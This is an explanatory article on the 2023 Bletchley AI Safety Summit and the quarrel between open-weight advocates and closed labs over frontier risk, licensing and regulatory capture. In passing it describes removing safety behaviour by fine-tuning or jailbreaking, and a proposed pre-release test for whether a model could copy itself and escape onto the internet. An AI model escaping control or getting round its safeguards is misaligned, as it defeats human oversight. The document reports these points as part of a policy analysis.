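# Open-weight developers and the frontier-risk agenda at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

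## What was the Bletchley summit, and what do "frontier" and "open-weight" mean?

The AI Safety Summit was the first global summit on the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where Allied codebreakers worked during the Second World War. On the opening day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text, the Bletchley Declaration.

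People were arguing about the summit's agenda before it began. The UK had chosen to concentrate on "frontier" AI, which roughly means the most capable models of the day and the ones about to follow. Some people who wanted developers to release their models for anyone to download distrusted that choice, including Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Meta (the owner of Facebook), and Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. They suspected that talk of catastrophic risks from frontier models would lead to rules that suited the companies that keep their models to themselves. Whether they were right depends partly on the summit's purpose and on some terms that both sides used loosely.

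### The two days at Bletchley Park

In the UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, which appeared on 25 September 2023, officials planned for about 100 participants, on the reasoning that a small meeting would allow a focused discussion. About 150 came, by the count in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK set them five objectives:

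- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act on them;
- a process for international collaboration on frontier safety, including support for national and international frameworks;
- measures that individual organisations should take;
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do and new standards to support governance;
- a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

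Nothing in the five commits anyone to a new law, though "frameworks" and "standards" left room for one.

On the first day, ministers, company representatives, academics and campaigners held open discussions in roundtables on the risks and on who should do what about them. The UK government published short notes on these conversations the same day in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), after going over the points with each roundtable's chair. On the second day, a group of world leaders and their deputies met the heads of AI companies and some civil society representatives.

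Both sides of the dispute attended the summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a list of confirmed attendees, includes Meta, the Mozilla Foundation and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models for download. It also includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which kept their leading models private.

The meeting produced two agreements, each joined by different parties. Only governments joined the first, the Declaration. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and to develop policies in response, while accepting that their approaches might differ by country. They also affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety. The Declaration attaches no rule or penalty to this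 responsibility and does not mention open models. New Zealand, which was listed as an attendee, did not join until October 2024.

The second agreement was about testing. Ten countries and the European Union took part, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the governments "recognise" that they have a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer evaluates frontier models before and after deployment, and "plan" to invest in the staff and science to do it. This language is softer than that of the UK government's Chair's Summary, which describes the same outcome as an agreement to state-led testing of the next generation of models before release. A reader who knows only the summary will think the companies promised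 more than the statement records.

The UK also used the summit to launch its AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models. The countries present welcomed the UK's plan for a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. South Korea and France agreed to host the next meetings.

### What the UK meant by "frontier AI"

The September introduction defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of work and that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". Later summit papers reuse this definition. The UK added that some narrow systems, built for a single task, might also have dangerous capabilities and deserved attention too. In the Declaration, governments included those narrow systems in the frontier itself.

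The UK government picked this scope because of two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as using a model to help mount a biological or cyber attack. The other was loss of control over advanced systems that behave in ways their makers did not intend. The government left bias, misinformation and job losses mostly to other international bodies and domestic policy, but insisted that it did not mean to minimise them.

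Under this definition, any model that is capable enough is frontier AI, whether anyone can download it or people can only use it through a company's website. On its face, then, the scope favoured neither camp.

In practice, the main examples in the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper from the week before the summit, were the closed models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. The government's companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), does name Meta among the few companies likely to develop frontier models in the near future. It also reports that most of the experts consulted did not expect openly released models to catch up with the leading laboratories, though it notes that Meta had the money to compete.

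The threshold also moves, because "today's most advanced models" refers to different systems every few months. A model can drop out of the frontier without losing any of its abilities. In 2023 the UK had not yet said where the threshold was, and the introduction describes work still under way to identify it. Llama 2, the best-known downloadable model that autumn, performed worse than OpenAI's GPT-4 by most measures, so on a strict reading the summit's agenda applied less to Llama 2 than to the models Meta might release next.

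### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A large language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. The biggest models of 2023 had hundreds of billions of them. When training starts, the weights are more or less random, and so are the model's predictions of the next word in a text. The developer then runs an enormous amount of text through the model, and after each prediction the training software adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next one. This stage, called pre-training, uses the vast majority of the computing power. A second, much cheaper stage, called fine-tuning, uses a smaller, carefully chosen set of data to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses.

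In 2023, the UK government put the total cost of the most capable models at tens of millions of pounds and expected it to reach hundreds of millions or even billions before long. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, explains in *Beyond the Binary* (2026) that a model's weights capture what it has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights therefore has the product of that spending.

An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download this file. The downloader can run the model privately, where nobody is likely to notice what they use it for, and can copy it and pass it on. For a tiny fraction of what pre-training cost, they can also fine-tune it to improve it at some task or to remove the safety behaviour that the developer put in. Neither they nor the developer can read the numbers and see why the model behaves as it does.

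Hardware limits some of this. In Annex A, the UK government observed that even running or fine-tuning an open model took more computing power than an average academic group had. That is true of the largest models, but developers often release models in several sizes, and the small ones need far less computing power.

With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines. Users send in text and get text back through either a product such as ChatGPT or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. The developer can monitor requests, block a customer, and change the model or switch it off at any time.

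Some of a closed model's capabilities can still spread beyond its developer. Researchers used answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train Alpaca, an openly released model without the same safety features. An employee or a hacker could also steal the weights.

A release of weights is permanent. The developer can take down the download page, withdraw permission or publish a safer version, but none of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded. According to *Beyond the Binary*, the central difficulty with advanced open models is that nobody can recall them and users can get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning or by "jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it.

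### From the LLaMA leak to Llama 2

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a set of four language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. It gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release policy as a balance of responsibility and openness.

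Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described the leak of Meta's model as the first of its kind from a major technology firm. Within days, users of 4chan claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, because its model was still relatively closed to the general public but available to every malicious person who looked for it.

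Four months later, on 18 July 2023, Meta dropped the application process. It released Llama 2's weights free for research and commercial use and called the model "open source" (Meta, 2023).

The label was wrong by the usual standard. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets users copy, modify and redistribute the model for free, but they may not use the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release must also ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse at its discretion. The user count is fixed at June 2023, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, so a start-up that passed 700 million users later would not need the separate licence. The clause affects only companies that were already that large, and those are the companies Meta competes with.

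A separate policy prohibits criminal uses, such as terrorism and fraud, and whole fields of activity: military work, weapons, the operation of critical infrastructure, and regulated or controlled substances. These prohibitions are contract terms. If a user breaches them, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model, but nothing in the software enforces the deletion.

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected within days of the release. Its statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, welcomed wider access to powerful models but asked Meta to correct its description. An open-source licence may not discriminate against any group of users or any field of work, and Llama 2's does both. For example, the group said, a ban on uses that involve controlled substances or critical infrastructure also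 rules out work that might greatly benefit society. EleutherAI, a non-profit research collective that publishes its own models, also applauded the release but accused Meta of spreading misinformation about the licence, according to The Decoder's *Meta's LLaMA 2 is not open source, says open source watchdog*.

At the time of the summit, "open source" had a settled meaning for ordinary software but not for AI. The Open Source Initiative finished version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, almost a year after Bletchley. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, and that they get what they need to do so: the parameters, the code and detailed information about the training data. A developer who publishes weights under a permissive licence but does not describe the training data in detail has an open-weight model that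 does not meet this definition. In 2023 most people ignored the distinction, including the UK government, which wrote of "open release (often referred to as open source)".

Speakers in the 2023 debate who defended "open source AI" were usually talking about open-weight models. Meta was the largest company releasing them. Mistral AI, a French start-up, released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 under a standard open-source software licence with none of Meta's restrictions, but it did not disclose the training data. Stability AI, a London company, was best known for the downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion. EleutherAI came closest to the strict sense of "open source", since it published data and code along with weights.

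OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, by contrast, offered access to their leading models only through products and APIs. The two camps overlapped, however. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer, but it was also Meta's "preferred partner" for Llama 2 and offered the model to its own cloud customers.

### Licensing, capture and entrenchment

Licensing is one of three terms used throughout the dispute for the feared outcome. Here it means requiring developers to get a government's permission before they train or release certain models. This is different from a license like Llama 2's, which is a contract between a developer and its users. Some participants at Bletchley suggested something close to government licensing. The UK government recorded a suggestion that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until someone proves it safe, which would create "gates" for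 it to pass before deployment.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules, or the officials who write them, come to serve the firms that the rules are meant to restrain. Before the summit, the UK government warned in Annex A, which is not a statement of policy, that a market with only a few closed models carried risks, and that these might be worse if the makers of those models had disproportionate influence over their own regulation.

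Entrenchment is the strengthening of leading firms' position by rules that burden newcomers more than incumbents. It can happen without capture, when honest officials write a sensible rule. The UK government noted in its discussion paper that newcomers in AI already faced high training costs and a shortage of specialised chips and staff. If a regulator then required a safety evaluation that cost every developer a million pounds, a company spending a hundred million on a model could easily afford it, but a university group or small start-up might decide not to release its model.

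## What did open-source advocates object to before the summit?

In the weeks before the summit, defenders of open models made three arguments, usually together. They argued that if governments wrote rules out of a fear of human extinction, those rules would entrench established AI companies. They also argued that openness makes AI less dangerous, because more people can examine a model and find its faults when anyone can download it. Finally, they argued that people were overstating catastrophic risk.

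None of these views depends on the others. Someone can fear extinction and also fear that licensing would leave AI in the hands of four or five firms, while people who think extinction is science fiction may have no opinion about open models. Much of the press coverage in late October 2023 presented a single quarrel between believers and sceptics, which obscured how much some of the opponents agreed on.

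### The complaint before October

Investors were already arguing that regulation would entrench incumbents. In June 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned of chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". In September, another venture capitalist, Bill Gurley, had an audience in Los Angeles shout that regulation is the friend of the incumbent (Mollman, 2023, *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI*). Gurley then showed them a newspaper headline about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urging the US Senate to regulate AI. He thought the incumbents were criticizing open source to officials because it was their biggest threat.

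Altman had been more equivocal with the senators in May. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but that they would still need to "comply with things". Mollman also pointed out that venture capitalists have their own money in start-ups that hope to overtake the leaders.

The suspicion had some basis. In March, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to favour openness in its early years. He expected everyone to see within a few years that releasing powerful AI was unwise. But he also said that, for the time being, competition was a more salient reason for secrecy than safety. His remarks explain why OpenAI kept its own models closed, but they are not evidence that it wanted to stop others from releasing theirs.

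Yann LeCun had also doubted predictions of catastrophe for months before the summit. In the spring he and Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who co-founded the research group Google Brain, argued against an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, Ng granted that AI might already be doing real harm, such as through bias or lost jobs, but distinguished this from speculation about "evil sentient killer robots". LeCun posted in April that people feared AI only because they believed in a "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone switches on a superintelligent system. By June he was calling the fear of extinction "preposterous", as Kahn (2023) reported in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*.

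### LeCun's interview with the Financial Times

LeCun combined the arguments in an interview with the Financial Times, which PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* dates to 19 October, less than two weeks before the summit. He confirmed that he would take part. He said that some of the leading technology companies had a "superiority complex" and thought the world could trust only them to develop AI safely. "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety," he said.

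He called it "incredibly counterproductive" to regulate research and development, but he did not object to regulating products. In a 1 November post that DailyAI reproduced, he said product rules were necessary where lives depended on the product, as with driver-assistance systems. He objected in particular to "arbitrary limits on computation levels", meaning rules that apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of computing power. Requiring a licence to train a model would clearly count as regulating research and development. A rule about releasing weights is harder to classify, because Meta had released Llama 2 for both research and commercial use.

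He told the newspaper that regulating advanced AI in 2023 would be like regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. Existing models, he said, did not understand how the world works and could not plan or really reason. He said a 17-year-old could learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car could teach itself in that time. In his view, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had been "consistently over-optimistic", and researchers still needed several conceptual breakthroughs to get near human-level intelligence. He thought the debate about extinction was premature until somebody could at least design a system that learned as well as a cat.

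LeCun expected machines to become smarter than people in most respects one day, but he thought people would stay in charge of them because he saw no link between intelligence and the wish to dominate. If there were one, he said, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He also thought developers could build "moral character" into their systems, much as societies use laws to govern people.

These arguments address the fear that AI will escape human control, but not the fear of misuse, which was the UK's other reason for holding the summit. A person could use a model to help carry out a biological attack even if the model had no goals of its own. On misuse, LeCun said only that people had once argued for controlling the internet on similar grounds, and that the internet had flourished because it stayed open and decentralised.

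The comparison with jets also has a weakness. Matt Clifford, who helped to organise the summit for the prime minister, told reporters that it was about "next year's models", according to Bloomberg's *AI doomers take center stage at the UK's AI Summit*. If he was right, the models in question were already being planned.

### The post of 29 October

Ten days after the interview, Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had called for a pause in AI development, wrote on X that he would love to hear LeCun make "arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked the British prime minister and the president of the European Commission for understanding that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the case that AI poses an existential risk. He listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who had made that case.

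So it was Tegmark who brought up lobbying in this exchange, and LeCun turned the accusation round. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei "are the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment", he replied, and they were attempting a regulatory capture of the AI industry. (The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* gave Sutskever's name in place of Amodei's, but the post names Amodei.)

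LeCun accused the academics of helping the lobbyists, not of lobbying themselves. He told Tegmark that Tegmark himself, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open research and development. Hinton and Bengio were old colleagues of LeCun's, and the three had shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

LeCun predicted that if the campaigns succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI". He thought this would "inevitably" happen if governments regulated open-source AI out of existence, and that the surviving companies would come from the West Coast of the United States and from China. He also expected AI systems to store humanity's knowledge and culture, so whoever ran them would control people's "entire digital diet". He argued that only open platforms could draw on contributions from everywhere, as Wikipedia does.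 Tangermann quoted him in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* as saying that openness was the only way for AI to reflect all of human knowledge.

The argument that a handful of companies could end up controlling AI is serious even if the accusation about lobbying is unfair. Training costs so much that this could happen under rules made in good faith, or with no rules at all. For the same reason, keeping open models legal might not be enough to prevent it. LeCun's scheme also depends on somebody paying to train the models that everyone else would share, and in 2023 the most prominent company doing so was Meta, his employer.

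Hassabis replied on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. He told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and that DeepMind was not seeking regulatory capture, according to NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He divided the risks into near-term harms such as deepfakes and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling very capable systems. He said governments needed to start discussing the last of these early, not "on the eve" of something dangerous. The next day he told Bloomberg that the criticisms were preposterous, the same word LeCun had used for the fear of extinction.

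Hassabis denied the motive, but LeCun might have taken his comments on policy as confirmation. Hassabis described misuse as a question about the "proliferation" of AI systems and "access" to them. Someone who thinks in those terms will probably want to limit who can obtain the most capable models, whether or not that limit also suits his company. CNBC also noted that DeepMind was closely informing the British government's approach to AI ahead of the summit.

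### Andrew Ng on licensing

Ng, who made the most specific objection of the critics, opposed licensing. In an interview with the Australian Financial Review in the last days of October, he said two bad ideas, that AI could wipe out humanity and that governments should impose burdensome licensing requirements, had together produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of requiring licences for AI. He said this would crush innovation. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) adds that he supported "thoughtful regulation" so long as it did not hold back development.

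Ng went further than LeCun in his claims about motive. He said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists then used this fear as a weapon. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that Ng named nobody, but that one person who seemed to fit his description was Altman, his former student at Stanford.

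A memo that leaked from Google in May gives some support to the part about competition. Its author wrote that open-source models were faster, more private and, "pound-for-pound", more capable than Google's, so at least one person at Google saw open models as a commercial threat. The memo is not evidence that Google invented a danger to counter that threat.

Hinton objected more to this accusation than to anything Ng had said about licences. On 31 October he said he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat, and called this a data point against the "big-tech conspiracy" theory. This is a good reply to the claim that companies created the fear, but it leaves open whether they were using a fear that others sincerely held. LeCun made that point in his answer, writing that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who wanted to protect their businesses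 by banning open research, code and models.

Hinton also attacked the idea that openness brings safety. "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer," he wrote sarcastically, adding that the good guys would always have bigger ones. Whether the comparison holds depends on the marginal risk of a downloadable model, which neither man discussed in the exchange. Elon Musk, who was also worried about extinction, told Ng that the danger lay in computing clusters that cost billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

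In the same few days LeCun gave two different accounts of his rivals' motives. He joked on X that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was releasing its models and "not lying about AI existential risk". According to VentureBeat, he then said that lying was a big word and that he had not used it. He thought some of his rivals were genuinely worried. In his view, they exaggerated the risk because they believed that superhuman AI was close and that it was acceptable for them to build it but not for "the populace".

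That version is more plausible than the one he had given the Financial Times, which described safety as a "guise". It is also harder to refute, because sincere people can press for rules that happen to favour them. But if the leaders are sincere, calling them lobbyists does not show that they are wrong about the risk.

Bengio took up that question on 2 November in Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023). LeCun was claiming that there was no problem, he said, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows". Bengio pointed out that LeCun accepted that AI might reach human-level abilities within a few years to a few decades. With that much uncertainty and such high stakes, Bengio thought it dangerous to dismiss the risk without strong evidence. The two men disagree about the burden of proof. LeCun would wait for a design that looks dangerous before regulating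 research, while Bengio wants good evidence of safety before anyone stops worrying.

Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had already clashed online in mid-October, when Bengio raised the risks of open-source AI platforms, according to Best of AI's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* (2023). Bengio was puzzled that colleagues who were generally rational and shared humanist values could disagree so strongly. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he looked to psychology for part of the explanation and asked for more humility.

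Bengio still shared much of LeCun's concern about entrenchment, though the two disagreed about whether it was the greatest danger. He called the concentration of power "the number two problem", after existential risk, and said that governments should listen to independent voices as well as to technology companies.

### Mozilla's joint statement

Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* in the week of the summit. It had more than 1,500 signatures by 7 November 2023 and 1,821 by December 2025, so most of the support came in the first days.

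The text is short and much milder than LeCun's posts. It does not mention the summit, licensing, extinction or any company. The signatories admit that openly available models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", since malicious people can abuse them and ill-equipped developers can deploy them. But they say the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny have made technology safer "time and time again". They call the idea that tight, proprietary control is the only way to protect society from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They warn that rushing towards the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation.

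They then propose three uses for openness:

- to speed up understanding of what AI can do and what harm it may cause, through independent research and shared knowledge;
- to increase public scrutiny and accountability, by helping regulators to adopt tools for monitoring large AI systems;
- to lower the barriers for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly.

The signatories wanted regulators to have better tools, so they were plainly not against regulation as such. They also wrote that they held "different, and sometimes divergent" perspectives, including on how people should manage and release open-source AI. They therefore had no common answer on how developers should release powerful models, which was exactly what governments were being asked to think about. Someone who believed that a few very dangerous models should stay closed could have signed in good conscience, because the statement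 denied that secrecy was the *only* path to safety, not that it was ever justified.

The breadth of the list owes something to this vagueness. Several names came from organisations with a stake in open models:

- LeCun and Joelle Pineau of Meta;
- Arthur Mensch and two colleagues from Mistral AI;
- Stella Biderman of EleutherAI;
- Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm.

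Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Yacine Jernite, who works on the social effects of the company's technology, also signed, as did Ng. The list also includes people who had spent years criticising the technology industry, which makes it unreasonable to call the signatories a front for Meta. These critics included Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa signed too.

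Two of the open-source advocates who signed the letter had a direct connection to the diplomacy. Jean-Noël Barrot was the digital affairs minister of France, which joined the Declaration that same week. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired one of the summit's roundtables. Barrot's signature did not commit his government, but it makes it hard to believe that the governments at Bletchley agreed on restricting open models.

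The signatories' central claim, that scrutiny makes technology safer, needs more support than they gave it. Scrutiny has a good record in ordinary open-source software, where a stranger can read the code, spot a flaw and publish a repair. Model weights do not allow this, because nobody can read them or recall them after release. Outside researchers can still learn a lot by running and altering an open model, so the claim may well be partly true, but the record of software cannot establish it.

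Mozilla's blog post *A Third Way on AI* (7 November 2023) gives only one concrete case of openness catching a problem, and it concerns bugs in the code of software tools that AI developers use. The post also claims that proprietary technologies are "just as likely" to be abused as open ones, which goes much further than the letter's statement that both carry risks.

Mozilla wrote in its blog post that some people were using the fear of existential risk to propose measures that would shut down open-source AI. It complained about "nods" towards licensing at the summit and quoted two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". Unlike LeCun, Mozilla also complained that the summit relied too much on companies regulating themselves. It wanted privacy law, enforcement of competition law and rules that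 hold companies accountable for harm. It acknowledged that open source was no panacea and that companies could twist it to consolidate their own power.

### The arguments at the AI Fringe

The AI Fringe was a series of public events in London in the week of the summit. Two people who spoke there about open source were more specific than most of those arguing online. Politico covered their remarks in a 3 November newsletter, which OpenUK (2023) reproduced.

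Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, an organisation for the UK's open-technology industry, argued that open models improve safety by reducing dependence on a single company. If hospitals, banks and government offices all depend on one company's model, a fault in it affects them all. Open models give people an alternative, she argued, and are far more transparent. People at the recent party conferences had told her "we need to regulate open-source", but when she asked them what open source was, "they could not answer that question".

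Peter Cihon, a senior policy manager at GitHub, the code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, said that when someone raised a possible misuse of AI, he asked how much worse AI made the existing problem and how much making the model openly available added to it. The second question is about marginal risk. If open release added a great deal, Cihon's test would count against publishing the weights.

He did not oppose regulation either, and said it "is needed today". But he wanted governments to regulate by use, with close scrutiny of high-risk applications whether the model behind them was open or closed, as in the European Union's AI Act. This approach works well for a company that puts a model into a hiring tool or a medical device, because a regulator can find the company. It does less about an anonymous person who downloads a model to commit a crime, because that person is already breaking the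 law and will not comply with a regulator's requirements.

Wendy Hall, a British computer scientist who sat in on the summit's roundtables, told Politico that the case for open source was "a bit like saying anyone can have a gun", but added that if governments banned it, "all the power goes to the big companies". Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, was more supportive. He told Politico at the summit that he had seen open source help tiny start-ups become billion-dollar companies within months, and that there should be "a very high bar" for restricting it. His comments were encouraging for people who feared that the British government was about to act against open models, though he was not announcing a policy.

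### Who held which argument

LeCun and Ng made all three arguments, which helps explain why reporters treated the arguments as one. Other critics of the summit's agenda made only one or two. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thought existential risk was a distraction from misinformation and other harms that were already happening, but his complaint was not about open models. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that Big Tech was exploiting to strengthen its position.

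| | Rules built on fear entrench large firms | Openness makes AI safer | Catastrophic risk is overstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | Yes | Yes, by signing Mozilla's statement | Yes |
| Andrew Ng | Yes, licensing above all | Yes, by signing Mozilla's statement | Yes |
| Mozilla's joint statement | Yes, if it is the wrong kind of rule | Yes | Not addressed |
| Amanda Brock | Not addressed | Yes | Not addressed |
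| Peter Cihon | Not addressed; wants rules based on use | Asks what risk openness adds | Asks what risk AI adds |
| Meredith Whittaker | Large firms exploit the fear | Not addressed | Yes |
| Aidan Gomez | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, as a focus for policy |
| Yoshua Bengio | Shares the worry about concentrated power | Warns of the risks | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Rejects the idea of a conspiracy | No | No |

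Mozilla's text does not address the last argument, but some of its signatories did. In an essay on his blog that October, the security expert Bruce Schneier described people's fear of a godlike, ungovernable AI and remarked that it "sounds like science fiction", though those who held it were serious (Schneier on Security (2023)). Leaving the argument out meant Mozilla could bring together people who would never have agreed on it.

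By the end of the summit's first day, Tegmark thought that "this debate is starting to melt away". He told Bloomberg that people who worried about loss of control had realised they needed those who warned about immediate harms as allies to get any safety standards. That may have been true of the dispute over near-term and long-term risks, but it did nothing to resolve the dispute over open models, because a small open-source developer could still be unable to meet a standard that satisfied both groups.

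### Meta's interest, and LeCun after Meta

LeCun accused his rivals of seeking rules that would help their businesses, but his own employer, Meta, stood to lose from the same rules. The Decoder suggested at the time that Meta might want its models to become for AI what Google's Android is for smartphones, a free operating system that everyone builds on. Meta could then sell additional services and draw on a large pool of developers who already knew its software, but restrictions on open weights would get in the way.

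The Decoder also pointed out that a researcher of LeCun's standing could work wherever he liked, and that he may have started Meta's open-source strategy himself. If so, the company had adopted his opinion.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and went on making the same arguments, which is some evidence that he had not made them only to defend Meta's strategy. He still has a commercial interest, but it now lies in the claim that today's leading systems are a dead end. His start-up, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, aims to build and sell AI that can predict how the physical world responds to actions. At Brown University (2026) in April, he told the audience that "AI sucks", because systems that manipulate language well are "completely helpless" in the physical world and almost none of them can foresee the results of what they do. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he did not expect the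 collapse in employment that some AI executives were predicting.

Ng's 2023 argument about regulatory capture resurfaced in July 2026, after Hassabis proposed a US-led standards body for AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that the body would be modelled on the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves, and that Hassabis said the heads of the other major laboratories agreed at a high level. Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that critics feared regulatory capture, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would have a much harder time.

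LeCun's position has hardly changed. At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, he compared an American ban on distributing Anthropic's most advanced models to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, according to TechCentral.ie. He considered it a fundamental flaw that American models were closed, while many new Chinese ones at least had open weights. He also used the printing press analogy in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun is also backing Tapestry, a project in which a global consortium would train one frontier model and each partner would then build and own a version suited to its country. This resembles the shared, Wikipedia-like platform he described in his post three days before Bletchley.

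## Were the closed labs steering the summit toward licensing?

LeCun's accusation of regulatory capture holds only if the closed companies wanted licensing that covered open models and pushed for it at Bletchley. OpenAI and Microsoft did publicly ask for licensing in 2023, in some detail. Their proposals would have left ordinary open models unrestricted but made it hard to publish the weights of a very powerful one. There is much less evidence that either company used the summit to pursue licensing.

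### Who wanted licences

Altman put his proposal to the US Senate on 16 May 2023. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he told Senator John Kennedy that he would form an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent experts would check the results.

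He told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, not for what models could do at the time. He said that getting there might take a long time. Read literally, his remarks meant that OpenAI would not have needed a licence for GPT-4.

Licensing also appealed to people outside the industry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, testified beside Altman and wanted a system that borrowed from US drug approval. Developers would have to show that a product's benefits outweighed its harms before they got a licence. At the same hearing, Christina Montgomery of IBM, one of the oldest large technology companies, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

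Six days later, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, expanded on the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits and restrict how widely a developer deployed them. Companies could first adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then enforce it.

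Microsoft published its own plan, *Governing AI* (2023), on 25 May. The company thought existing law could deal with most applications but wanted a new agency for the most powerful general-purpose models, as Fortune (2023) reported. It proposed licences both for those models and for the data centres that train and run them. OpenAI had suggested a lighter measure, tracking the use of computing power and energy. The data-centre licences would have applied to Microsoft's own large data centres, but also to any smaller cloud company that wanted to compete with it.

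Microsoft still supported licensing that autumn. Its blog post *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), published seven weeks before the summit, endorsed a framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley that included a licensing regime under an independent oversight body.

The evidence on the other closed labs is thinner. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compared the need to stop harmful AI from spreading with the Baruch Plan, a failed attempt in 1946 to put the world's atomic weapons under United Nations control. The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) treated the remark as a turning point. The remark shows that Clark was thinking about proliferation, but it was not a proposal for licences. Two researchers at Google DeepMind co-wrote a paper that discussed licensing, though not on the company's behalf.

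In his post of 29 October, LeCun named the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He did not name Microsoft, Meta's partner for Llama 2, although Microsoft and OpenAI had made the clearest corporate requests for licensing.

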